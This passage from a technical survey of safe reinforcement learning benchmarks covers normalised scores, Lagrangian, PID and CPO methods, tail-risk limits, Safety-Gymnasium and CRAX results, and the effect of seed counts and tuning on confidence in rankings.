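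where $\varepsilon$ is a millionth and prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO reaches a return of 20, a cost of 75 and a cost rate of 0.06. An agent with a return of 10, a cost of 35 and a cost rate of 0.03 then has a normalised return of 0.5, a violation of 10/50 = 0.2 and a normalised cost rate of 0.5.

The violation score can't go below zero, so runs that end under the limit don't offset runs that end over it. If one run ends at a cost of 20 and another at 30, their average cost is exactly the limit of 25, but their average violation in this example is 0.05. One should therefore expect small positive violations from a method that hits the limit on average.

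The normalised cost rate doesn't show whether a run stayed within the cost limit of 0.025 during training. If PPO's cost rate is 0.06, a normalised value of 0.25 means a cost rate of 0.015, well below the limit. If PPO's is 0.2, the same value means 0.05, which is double the limit. All three scores also depend on how good the PPO run was. A research group that normalises by its own, better-tuned PPO will get lower normalised returns for the same agents, so published normalised scores are comparable only if they use the same PPO results.

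### How Lagrangian methods enforce the limit

The workable range for a fixed penalty can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. The robot learned to earn a high reward but incurred very high costs when the penalty weight was 1, and it never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5.

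A *Lagrangian method* learns the weight, written $\lambda$, along with the policy. It looks for a solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm averages their costs to estimate $J_c$.
2. The algorithm updates the weight to $\max(0,\ \lambda+K(J_c-d))$, where $K$ is a small constant. The weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.
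3. The algorithm changes the policy a little in the direction that increases $J_r-\lambda J_c$.

Ray and colleagues built two versions. PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO for the third step, and TRPO-Lagrangian uses TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an older algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The weakness of the method shows up in a small example with $K=0.01$ and invented costs:

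| Round | Cost per episode | Cost minus limit | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 65 | 40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 10 | −15 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 5 | −20 | 0.75 |

When the cost comes down to the limit in round 4, the weight is at its highest, so the cost keeps falling. The weight then shrinks for as long as the cost is under the limit, and by the time the cost is back at 25, the weight is too low to hold it there, so the cost swings above and below the limit. Stooke and colleagues saw such swings, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym environments. Mathematicians have proved that Lagrangian methods converge to policies that stay within the limit if the weight changes more slowly than the policy, but many of the policies before convergence can still be unsafe.

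Engineers know this problem from thermostats and autopilots. The update in step 2 adds up past errors, which control engineers call *integral* control, and Stooke and colleagues added the two other parts of a standard PID controller:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I$ is the running sum of past values of $\Delta$ (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_P=0.02$, $K_I=0.01$ and no third term, the costs in the first four rounds of the table would give weights of 1.5, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.1. The weight now comes down before the cost reaches the limit. The third term reacts to a rising cost even when the cost is under the limit, so it can prevent some violations as well as correct them.

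In tests on four Safety Gym environments, the proportional term reduced total excess cost over a wide range of $K_I$. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the swings, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues averaged four runs per setting and tuned the controller by hand.

They also found that the scale of the reward affects learning. Multiplying all rewards in PointGoal1 by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but has the same effect on learning as dividing the controller's settings by 10. A Lagrangian method with the same settings may therefore do well in one environment and badly in another just because the rewards are larger. Rescaling the reward and cost parts of each update to equal size removed nearly all of the difference.

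### How Constrained Policy Optimization enforces the limit

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced two years before Safety Gym, has no weight that carries over from round to round. It asks at every update which small change to the policy promises the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If $\theta_k$ stands for the current parameters of the policy, one update goes as follows:

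1. The agent runs its policy for a batch of episodes. From these the algorithm estimates the current excess $c=J_c-d$, the direction $g$ in which return rises fastest, and the direction $b$ in which cost rises fastest. It also estimates a matrix $H$, which measures how much a change in the parameters alters the agent's behaviour.
2. It treats return and cost as straight lines near $\theta_k$ and solves

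$$\max_\theta\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta .$$

3. If no change that small can bring the predicted cost within the limit, it ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost most.
4. It shortens the step if necessary, until the estimates from the batch agree that the new policy meets the conditions.

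Suppose a policy has a single parameter, with $H=1$ and $\delta=0.02$, so each update can move the parameter by at most 0.2. Return and cost both rise with the parameter, the cost by 20 per unit. If the current cost is 15 per episode, the algorithm raises the parameter by the full 0.2, for a predicted cost of 19. If the cost is 27, the algorithm lowers the parameter by 0.1, just enough to bring the predicted cost to the limit of 25. If the cost is 31, reaching the limit would require lowering the parameter by 0.3, so the algorithm lowers it by the maximum of 0.2, and the predicted cost is 27, still over the limit.

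Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can overshoot. If the algorithm solves the problem with the exact size limit $\delta$ on each change, the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected difference, over all states, that the new policy's choice of action makes to future cost. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 allows an overshoot of 140. But with costs of 0 or 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so in this case the guarantee rules out nothing. Any practical evidence for CPO has to come from experiments.

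In early experiments on two tasks with simulated robots, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there, while a Lagrangian-style method often overcorrected or undercorrected. In one run of the Lagrangian-style method, the four-legged robot stayed roughly at the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the method could adjust the weight on cost.

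### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms in all 18 environments with constraints. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds each. They tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results were not the best each algorithm could do. The normalised scores at the end of training were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
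|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Newer algorithms have since joined the comparison, but these older results illustrate the ranking rule. CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but its excess over the limit was more than half of PPO's, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate, so neither dominates the other.

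The result for CPO contradicted the 2017 experiments. Ray and colleagues blamed errors in CPO's approximations and inferred that Safety Gym was harder than the earlier tasks. They also left out a component used in most of the 2017 experiments, in which CPO limited a stricter cost that included a learned prediction of entering an unsafe state soon. Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO nearly kept to the limit without this component, so the omission probably isn't the whole explanation. Joshua Achiam is an author of the papers on CPO, Safety Gym and PID control, which makes a poor result for CPO more believable. He later wrote that Safety Gym had revealed CPO's limitations and prompted the work on PID control.

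The low returns of the Lagrangian methods are harder to judge, because nobody knows the highest return possible at a cost of 25. PPO ignores hazards, so a careful agent may not be able to match its return. In the Goal environments, though, a detour around a hazard takes only about a dozen steps, which suggests that a skilled and careful robot could come close. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.354 at level 1 and 0.126 at level 2. Some of that drop may reflect a harder trade-off, but much of it is probably a failure to learn.

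The ranking also depends on the choice of environments. For groups with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six, which needs about a fifth of the training steps. On this subset, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.565 and a cost rate of 0.322, against 0.38 and 0.323 for PPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore dominates on the subset, but the 0.001 difference in cost rate is meaningless with three seeds. Four of the six environments use Point, the easiest robot to steer, and all the constrained methods have higher returns on the subset than on the full set.

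### Safety through inactivity

On the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised violation of 0.021 and a return of 0.0. Judged by its cost alone, it was one of the safest agents in the study. It had also made no net progress on its task. Doggo is able to walk and find goals, since PPO and TRPO both earned high returns with it, but the constrained methods that kept the limit failed to learn a way of moving that was both useful and safe. (PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was still about a fifth of PPO's, so the robot was not motionless throughout training.)

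The separate return score makes this failure visible, but the ranking rule doesn't penalise it enough. A robot in a Goal environment with its motors unplugged would have a return, cost and cost rate of zero, because every episode starts in a safe state and the hazards don't move. Another agent could dominate it only with a cost rate of zero, which rules out any robot that touched a hazard during training. The unplugged robot would also rank above a skilled one whose final policy has a cost of 26.

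The problem persists in recent work. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added feedback from an image-recognition model to PPO-Lagrangian and tested it in driving simulators. In the hardest setting of one simulator, the share of episodes over the cost limit fell from 39.2% to 26.0%. But 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for plain PPO-Lagrangian. This increase is larger than the fall in violations, so less active driving could account for the whole improvement, though Tetteh and Fleming say only that it may account for part of it.

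The average return would not have shown this. It rose from −653 to −468, but a car that barely moves earns about zero, which raises an average that low. On a racetrack in another simulator, where they measured distance travelled, lower cost largely went with shorter distances, and no car completed even one stage of the route.

One remedy is to count only safe successes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal, and the number in which it does so without violating any constraint. An idle agent scores zero on both. In Safety Gym, where a robot can reach many goals in one episode, a designer could count each goal that the robot reaches without an unsafe step since the previous goal. An episode spent standing still and an episode spent hitting gremlins would both add nothing to this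 count, so it works best alongside the cost measures.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, build a similar idea into training. Their algorithm labels an episode bad if it exceeds the cost limit or if its return is too low, and the agent learns to avoid both. But a return counts as too low only if it is more than one standard deviation below the average of recent episodes, so if the robot is idle in all of them, none is labeled bad for its return.

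### Oscillation and long training runs

One flaw that Ray and colleagues acknowledge in cost rate is that it averages over training. A run in which every episode has a cost of 25 gets the same cost rate as one that alternates between long, equal periods at 0 and 50, even though most people would trust the robot in the first run more.

Other measures can tell these runs apart. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes that exceed the limit and the average excess in those episodes:

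$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{N_{\text{over}}}{N_{\text{all}}},\qquad \text{violation magnitude}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{over}}}\sum_{i\,:\,C_i>d}(C_i-d),$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$. The steady run has a violation rate of 0. The alternating run has a rate of one half and a magnitude of 25. Researchers need both numbers, since a run that always costs 26 has a violation rate of 1 and has done hardly any more harm than the limit allows.

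Counting single episodes is also stricter than the limit itself, which applies to the average cost. Because costs vary between episodes, a policy that averages exactly 25 meets the limit but may go over 25 in about half of its episodes. *CSPO* (2026) avoids this mismatch by averaging the cost over each epoch (one round of training) and counting the epochs that are over the limit. It also measures how many epochs the agent needs to get back under the limit and how much of its return it keeps in the meantime. The count of unsafe epochs is useful for studying oscillation, but it is a poor measure of safe exploration because it leaves out the first 30% of training, when an untrained robot is most likely to hurt someone.

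Cost rate also falls as training gets longer. Suppose a robot takes 200,000 unsafe steps in its first million and then settles at a safe 10 per episode. After 10 million steps its cost rate is 0.029, which is over the 0.025 mark. After 100 million steps it is about 0.012, less than half the mark, even though the total cost is about four times as large. The ranking rule therefore compares only runs of equal length. A plot of total cost against the number of steps would show the early unsafe steps however long the run is.

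Comparing runs of equal length is fair only if the count starts at the same point for every algorithm. Hoang and colleagues, whose cost limit is 18, start their algorithm from a policy they had already trained with PPO-Lagrangian at a limit of 28. They chose the looser limit because it would produce more high-reward episodes and more unsafe ones to learn from. In one experiment, this pretraining took up to 30 million steps. A cost rate for the whole procedure has to include those steps, or an algorithm can look safer than it is because the accidents happened while another algorithm was training the initial policy.

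### Limits that would catch rare disasters

A limit on expected cost does little to constrain any single episode, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes of its own safety guarantee. Because costs can't be negative, a policy that averages 25 can go over 100 in at most a quarter of its episodes, but that is still a lot if each one is a catastrophe. Tetteh and Fleming report the share of episodes that cost more than four times the limit, which they call the *catastrophe rate*. For plain PPO-Lagrangian, it was 14.0% in their easiest driving setting and 31.6% in the hardest. Only the first rate is compatible with keeping the average cost within the limit.

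Two policies can have the same average cost even if policy X incurs a cost of 20 in every episode and policy Y incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 50 and zero in the rest.

| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes that cost more than 25 | 0% | 2% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 20 | 400 |
| Episodes without any unsafe step | 0% | 98% |

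X and Y count as equally safe under Safety Gym's limit of 25, but they would not under any of the three stricter kinds of limit that Ray and colleagues mention.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad episode, for example $P(\sum_t c_t\ge 100)\le 0.01$. X passes this test and Y fails. But the constraint counts an episode with a total of 1,000 the same as one with a total of 100, so it gives an agent that has reached 100 no reason to stop.

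A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) caps the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. With a limit of 25 on the worst 5%, X passes and Y fails with an average of 400, which would be lower if Y's disasters were smaller. This is probably the best of the three measures when harms vary widely in severity. However, the result depends on the percentage someone chooses, and Y's average falls to 200 if the limit applies to the worst 10%.

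Per-state limits apply to every state separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c(s,a)]\le d\quad\text{for every state } s .$$

With costs of 0 or 1, this constraint caps the probability of an unsafe step in each state, and $d$ must be between 0 and 1. The agent can no longer make up for a dangerous moment by being careful for the rest of the episode. A robot in the middle of a hazard can't get out in one step, so it breaks any such limit as soon as it is there, and it can comply only by never going that far in. This suits harms that must not happen at all. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores agents similarly. It counts an episode as safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint, and it also reports the largest violation in any episode.

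Y looks far better than X if we compare only the share of fully safe episodes. Which policy is actually better depends on what the cost represents. If one unsafe step kills somebody, Y is better because it kills in one episode out of 50, while X kills in every episode. If an unsafe step only scratches the paint, X is better because it never wrecks the car. Benchmark designers can't make this choice for users, but they can publish the costs of all test episodes so that anyone can compute all four rows of the table.

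Rare disasters also take many episodes to measure. In a batch of 30 episodes, Y has a 55% chance of showing no disaster. A Lagrangian method would then estimate its cost as zero and lower the weight on safety. Tests can miss rare disasters too. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that keeps the limit of 25, averages the final policy's cost over 128 episodes. That is enough to estimate a typical cost, but a disaster that happens on average once in 100 episodes has a 28% chance of not appearing. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses 1,000 test episodes for each trained policy, which leaves almost no chance of missing a disaster that common. The largest violation it reports can rise but never fall as test episodes are added, so comparisons on that measure need equal numbers of episodes.

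### Separate scores for training and testing

*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 project page, proposes separate measures for training and testing, with statistical uncertainty reported for the test scores. Safety Gym partly does this, since its cost rate covers training and its average cost describes the final policy. But Ray and colleagues take the final averages from the last rounds of training, when the agent is still learning and choosing its actions partly at random. A separate test would freeze the policy and run it in new episodes, as in deployment.

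A stricter requirement than the cost-rate condition is that $J_c(\pi_k)\le d$ for every policy $\pi_k$ the agent uses while learning. Stooke and colleagues state this as the ideal, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines safety during learning in the same way. The alternating run from the previous example meets the cost-rate condition but violates the stricter one in half of its rounds.

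Scoring safety during training separately from the safety of the final policy makes it easier to leave one out. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its final cost stays below 25, and report violations during training in an appendix.

Test scores also depend on how researchers choose the policy to test. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* saves policies during training, picks one per run using short ten-episode tests, and then tests it on 1,000 episodes. The long test gives a fair estimate for the chosen policy. But if the cost swings between 0 and 50 during training, this procedure can pick a policy from one of the safe periods, and its test scores will then look the same as those of a robot that was safe throughout training.

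## Keeping a safety benchmark fast, varied and repeatable

Safety Gym became hard to install within a few years because it connects to the MuJoCo simulator through mujoco-py, a Python package whose developers ended support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Safety-Gymnasium* that installation therefore depends on particular compiler versions, and that conflicts with the numerical library NumPy cause errors. They also found that the optional lidar, which traces rays through the scene, misses low objects.

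Safety Gym also had other limitations from the start. The safety constraints in its ready-made environments only require a robot to stay out of certain areas or avoid touching certain objects, so they can't test whether it keeps to a speed limit or stays under a low ceiling. The simulation also runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), and slow runs limit how many seeds and settings a research group can try.

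### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium connects to MuJoCo directly and installs with a single command. It keeps Safety Gym's three robots and three tasks, and adds a racing car with realistic steering and Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors. Ji and colleagues also improved Point and Car, which used to shake too much as they moved, so even environments that kept their old names differ slightly from the originals.

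The velocity constraint is probably the most useful addition. The robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which it exceeds a speed limit. The same movement therefore earns the reward and causes the violation, whereas in the Goal task the robot can stay safe by taking a short detour. The results are easier to judge because the best safe policy is to run just under the limit. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than PPO and earned 45% less reward. Much of that loss was unavoidable, since PPO had earned its reward by speeding.

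According to Ji and colleagues, every constrained method kept its average cost within the limit of 25 on the velocity tasks. This is true only of the average over the six robots, and a low cost with one robot does not make up for exceeding the limit with another. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 24.4, but its cost was 3.6 with the Ant robot and 59.9 with Humanoid, more than double the limit.

The suite also includes environments for several agents, in which each agent controls part of one body (Ant's front legs, for instance) and has its own costs. Agents that learn from camera images train in construction sites and racetracks instead of among Safety Gym's plain geometric shapes. In another set of tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball while keeping the joints of a forefinger within a restricted range. The hand tasks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can simulate many copies of a scene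 at once, but the rest of the suite runs on CPUs.

Ji and colleagues also object that Safety Gym's aggregate cost of 0 or 1 discards information an agent could learn from. The objection is reasonable, but with a graded or summed cost, a limit of 25 would no longer mean 25 unsafe steps, so new results would not be comparable with older ones.

Some of the old problems remain. At level 2 of the Goal task with Doggo, all eight constrained methods met the cost limit, but none had a return above 0.3, compared with 42 for PPO. Normalising by PPO's return can also inflate scores. In PointPush1, one constrained method had a return of 4.35, while PPO's was 0.82. The resulting normalised return of 5.3 mostly reflects PPO's failure to learn the task.

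### One algorithm, several programs

With the environments, Ji and colleagues released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and compared some of them with earlier implementations. These are their results for PointGoal1, with the return as a multiple of PPO's and the cost as a multiple of the limit:

| Algorithm | Code | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| CPO | OpenAI's original | 0.81 | 1.99 |
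| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.28 | 2.05 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | OpenAI's original | 0.66 | 0.77 |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed comfortably within the limit with OpenAI's code, but with SafePO it exceeded the limit by half and earned less reward. A paper could therefore report that PPO-Lagrangian is safe or unsafe in PointGoal1 depending on which implementation was used. Some of the difference may be luck, since the comparison used few seeds. But anyone who compares a new method with an old one should say whose code they ran, and preferably check that it reproduces the original results.

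Ji and colleagues summarise the comparison by dividing the average return by the average cost, and SafePO comes out ahead for every algorithm. This ratio is a bad score for a constrained problem because it can rank an almost idle agent above one that gets far more return within the cost limit. An agent with a return of 0.1 and a cost of 0.05 has a ratio of 2, while one with a return of 0.9 and a cost of 1, exactly at the limit, has a ratio of 0.9.

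### What the smaller suites add

Several other suites test things that Safety Gym leaves out. Bullet-Safety-Gym (Gronauer, 2022) uses a different physics engine and includes a drone, so the agent has to control its height as well as its path. GUARD (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds drones and jointed arms, and lets users combine them with a wider choice of tasks and constraints. In HASARD (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), the agent sees only the screen of a first-person shooting game and has to recognise dangers in the picture, whereas Safety Gym's lidar reports each kind of object separately.

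*Safe-Control-Gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2022) is closer to control engineering. It uses small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or flying a quadrotor, and supplies the equations of motion. Researchers can therefore compare learning algorithms with conventional controllers, which start from a model of the system. Safety Gym did not offer this comparison, and researchers should make it before anyone trusts a learned controller with a real machine.

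DSRL, a collection of data sets that Liu, Guo and colleagues published in 2023, is for *offline* safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of earlier behaviour and never acts during training. Because the agent doesn't explore, it has no accidents while it learns, though many may have happened while the recordings were being made. But it also can't try an action to find out whether the action is safe, so it may misjudge situations that the recordings don't cover.

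*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this setting that stayed within the cost limit in 35 of 38 tasks. The method discards every recorded episode that exceeded the limit and trains on the rest. At each step, the agent receives a number for the cost it may still incur. If the limit is 25 and a recorded episode cost 10 in total, the method adds 15 to that number throughout, so every episode appears to start with the full allowance. The agent can then learn from all the safe episodes, including the very cautious ones, under the same starting conditions it will have in use. A good score here is evidence only that the final policy is safe. Safety Gym's cost rate can't be calculated, because the agent takes no training steps in the environment.

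### CRAX

CRAX, the newest of these suites, mainly addresses slow simulation. It runs on MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and keeps both simulation and learning on one chip. Tomilin and colleagues claim training up to 200 times faster than on comparable CPU benchmarks. In their own measurements on three tasks, its peak simulation speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few parallel environments, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 simulated steps per second, while CRAX reached about a million on two of the tasks.

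CRAX reached 621,000 steps per second on one task. At that speed, a run of 500 million steps takes about 13 minutes, compared with seven hours at 20,000 steps per second. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full set of experiments in two weeks on one GPU, and estimate that it would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

CRAX has eight tasks, and each comes in three levels that mainly change one thing:

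| Task | What the robot must do | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach goals without entering or hitting hazards | More and more varied hazards |
| Push | Push a block to a goal while avoiding hazards | The goal moves |
| Circle | Circle a point without leaving the permitted area | The area shrinks and hazards appear |
| Velocity | Run without exceeding a speed limit | The limit falls by up to half |
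| Height | Move forward under a low ceiling | The ceiling drops from 1.30 to 1.00 metres |
| Pathway | Walk without stepping into hazards | The gaps between hazards shrink |
| Lift | Walk on six legs while keeping some feet off the floor | Two, three, then four forbidden feet |
| Reach | Touch a target with an arm while avoiding hazards | More hazards |

Constraints on posture and foot placement are new compared with Safety-Gymnasium. They matter for walking robots, which can do harm by how they move as well as where they go.

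Tomilin and colleagues keep the cost limit at 25, but its strictness depends on the task. In Goal, a robot inside a hazard incurs a higher cost the closer it is to the centre, so briefly crossing the edge adds little cost. Episodes also range from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in Velocity. If each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, the limit permits violations on 12.5% of steps in Reach and 1.25% in Velocity. The inherited tasks are also harder than the originals. On Ant Velocity, the one task they could match closely, PPO-Lagrangian reached a return near 3,000 and a cost around 25 in both suites, which is a useful check on the simulator. For Goal and Push, they warn against comparing scores with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

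### Wins and violations in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods, with plain PPO as an unconstrained baseline. They ran each method on each task with ten seeds, for 500 million steps per run. According to the main text, the scores are averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but according to an appendix they are sums from the training episodes.

Three of the methods are variants of PPO that use a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian weight and a PID-controlled weight, respectively. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations. P3O increases a penalty while the cost is over the limit. Like CPO, FOCOPS limits each policy update, but with simpler calculations. CRPO improves the reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and otherwise reduces the cost.

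A method *wins* a task if it has the highest return among the methods with an average cost below 25. The table shows each method's wins and its share of safe tasks at levels 1, 2 and 3. The last two columns count the safe results among all 24 combinations of task and level. The first of these uses the limit of 25, and the second, added for comparison, allows costs of up to 27.

| Method | Wins at levels 1, 2, 3 | Safe at levels 1, 2, 3 | Safe, of 24 | Cost up to 27, of 24 |
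|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1, 1, 0 | 25%, 12%, 0% | 3 | 3 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 0, 0, 1 | 88%, 38%, 25% | 12 | 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2, 0, 0 | 88%, 100%, 100% | 23 | 24 |
| PPO with PID | 0, 0, 1 | 100%, 50%, 88% | 19 | 24 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1, 0, 0 | 38%, 25%, 12% | 6 | 6 |
| P3O | 2, 3, 3 | 62%, 75%, 75% | 17 | 21 |
| FOCOPS | 1, 2, 3 | 75%, 88%, 88% | 20 | 23 |
| CRPO | 1, 2, 0 | 75%, 62%, 38% | 14 | 21 |

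No method is best on every measure. P3O has the most wins and PPO-Lagrangian is the safest, but PPO-Lagrangian often earns low returns. At level 3 of Goal, for instance, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 7.0 and P3O earned 56.0, and both stayed within the limit.

The ranking depends heavily on the strict cut-off. The PID method was safe in only half of the level 2 tasks, but its four failures were narrow, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. FOCOPS had the best return of any method at level 1 of Goal, but PPO-Lagrangian won because FOCOPS had a cost of 25.1. PPO-Sauté and the fixed penalty failed by wider margins, often with costs at least twice the limit.

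Some of the wins mean very little. At level 3 of Lift, five methods stayed within the cost limit but none had a return above 0.1, so P3O won with a robot that had learned nothing useful. PPO, which has no safety constraint, won two tasks because its cost happened to stay below the limit of 25. A limit that an unconstrained agent meets by accident can't show whether a safety method works. PPO's return also isn't an upper bound on what a safe agent can achieve, since FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 at level 2 of Goal, compared with 30.0 for PPO.

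All of these results come from agents that receive measurements of their surroundings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four of the methods on camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. On five of the eight tasks, even PPO learned nothing useful from images, so the team could compare safety only on Goal, Push and Circle, and only at level 1. A camera on the robot led to lower returns than the usual measurements, and an outside camera lowered returns further and made the limit harder to meet. Learning safe behavior from images remains largely unsolved in CRAX.

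### Cost while learning

For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues added up the excess cost during training, as Stooke and colleagues did, and divided it by the limit and the length of training:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(0,\ C(t)-d\big)\,dt ,$$

where $C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A robot that incurs a cost of 75 per episode for the first half of training and 20 for the rest scores 1, because it exceeds the limit by 50 half of the time, or by 25 on average.

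P3O, the method with the most wins, also violated the limit most during training on nearly every level 1 task where violations occurred. On Humanoid Velocity, its score was above 1. It also learned quickly, so part of its advantage may come from taking risks early. All four methods ended within the limit on Humanoid Velocity, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout training, and it barely learned to run. The PID method violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated it.

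This measurement belongs in the main results of a benchmark for safe exploration, but Tomilin and colleagues report it only for level 1. They may have had little reason to do more, because training runs this long are hardly practical outside a simulator. The six-legged robot in Lift takes 20 steps per second, so 500 million steps would take it about 290 days of continuous walking.

### Seeds and confidence intervals

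A random seed determines the chance events in a training run, such as the initial policy and the layouts. Two runs of the same algorithm with different seeds can produce policies that perform very differently. Testing a policy on more episodes gives a better estimate of its performance, but doesn't show whether it came from a lucky seed.

A *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty. If $n$ runs have an average score of $\bar x$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the usual 95% interval is

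$$\bar x\ \pm\ t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_n$ is a factor from a statistical table that corrects for estimating $s$ from few runs. If somebody repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the algorithm's true average, provided the scores roughly follow a bell curve. With an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, the intervals are:

| Seeds | $t_n$ | Interval |
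|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 30 ± 90 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 30 ± 25 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 30 ± 12 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 30 ± 7 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 30 ± 5 |

The first few seeds narrow the interval most because they reduce both $t_n$ and $1/\sqrt n$. After that, $t_n$ hardly changes, so halving the interval takes four times as many runs.

Tomilin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained all eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks. On average, the half-width of the interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, then shrank slowly. With ten seeds it was still around 30% for Push, Lift and Pathway, but only 5% for Goal and Circle. P3O's two wins at level 1 were in Lift and Pathway, where it beat PPO-Lagrangian by 7% and 2%, margins far too small to tell which algorithm is better.

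Three seeds can also give a misleadingly narrow interval. This happened on Reach and Push, where the first three runs had similar results and later runs had different ones. If an algorithm fails to learn in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all succeed, and an 11% chance that ten will. An interval calculated from three successes doesn't reflect the risk of failure. The 2019 Safety Gym results, which used three seeds, can separate CPO from the Lagrangian methods, but not two methods with similar scores in one environment.

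In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed that conclusions drawn from average scores alone on a benchmark of Atari games could differ substantially from those of a proper statistical analysis. They recommend reporting confidence intervals for scores that combine many tasks, calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs of each task. They also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which makes occasional failures visible.

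They also suggest using the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so that a few extreme results don't dominate. This is sensible for returns, but for costs it discards the most dangerous runs. If eight runs have costs of 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 and 400, the interquartile mean is 20 and the ordinary mean is 67.5. The ordinary mean gives a better warning of the dangerous run, and a list of all eight costs shows it most clearly.

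### Tuning budgets

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. PPO's *clip* setting, which has nothing to do with safety, limits how much an update can gain from changing the probability of an action. Tomilin and colleagues used a value of 0.3 in their main experiments. When they lowered it to 0.1, the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and P3O on Push rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while costs stayed close to the limit.

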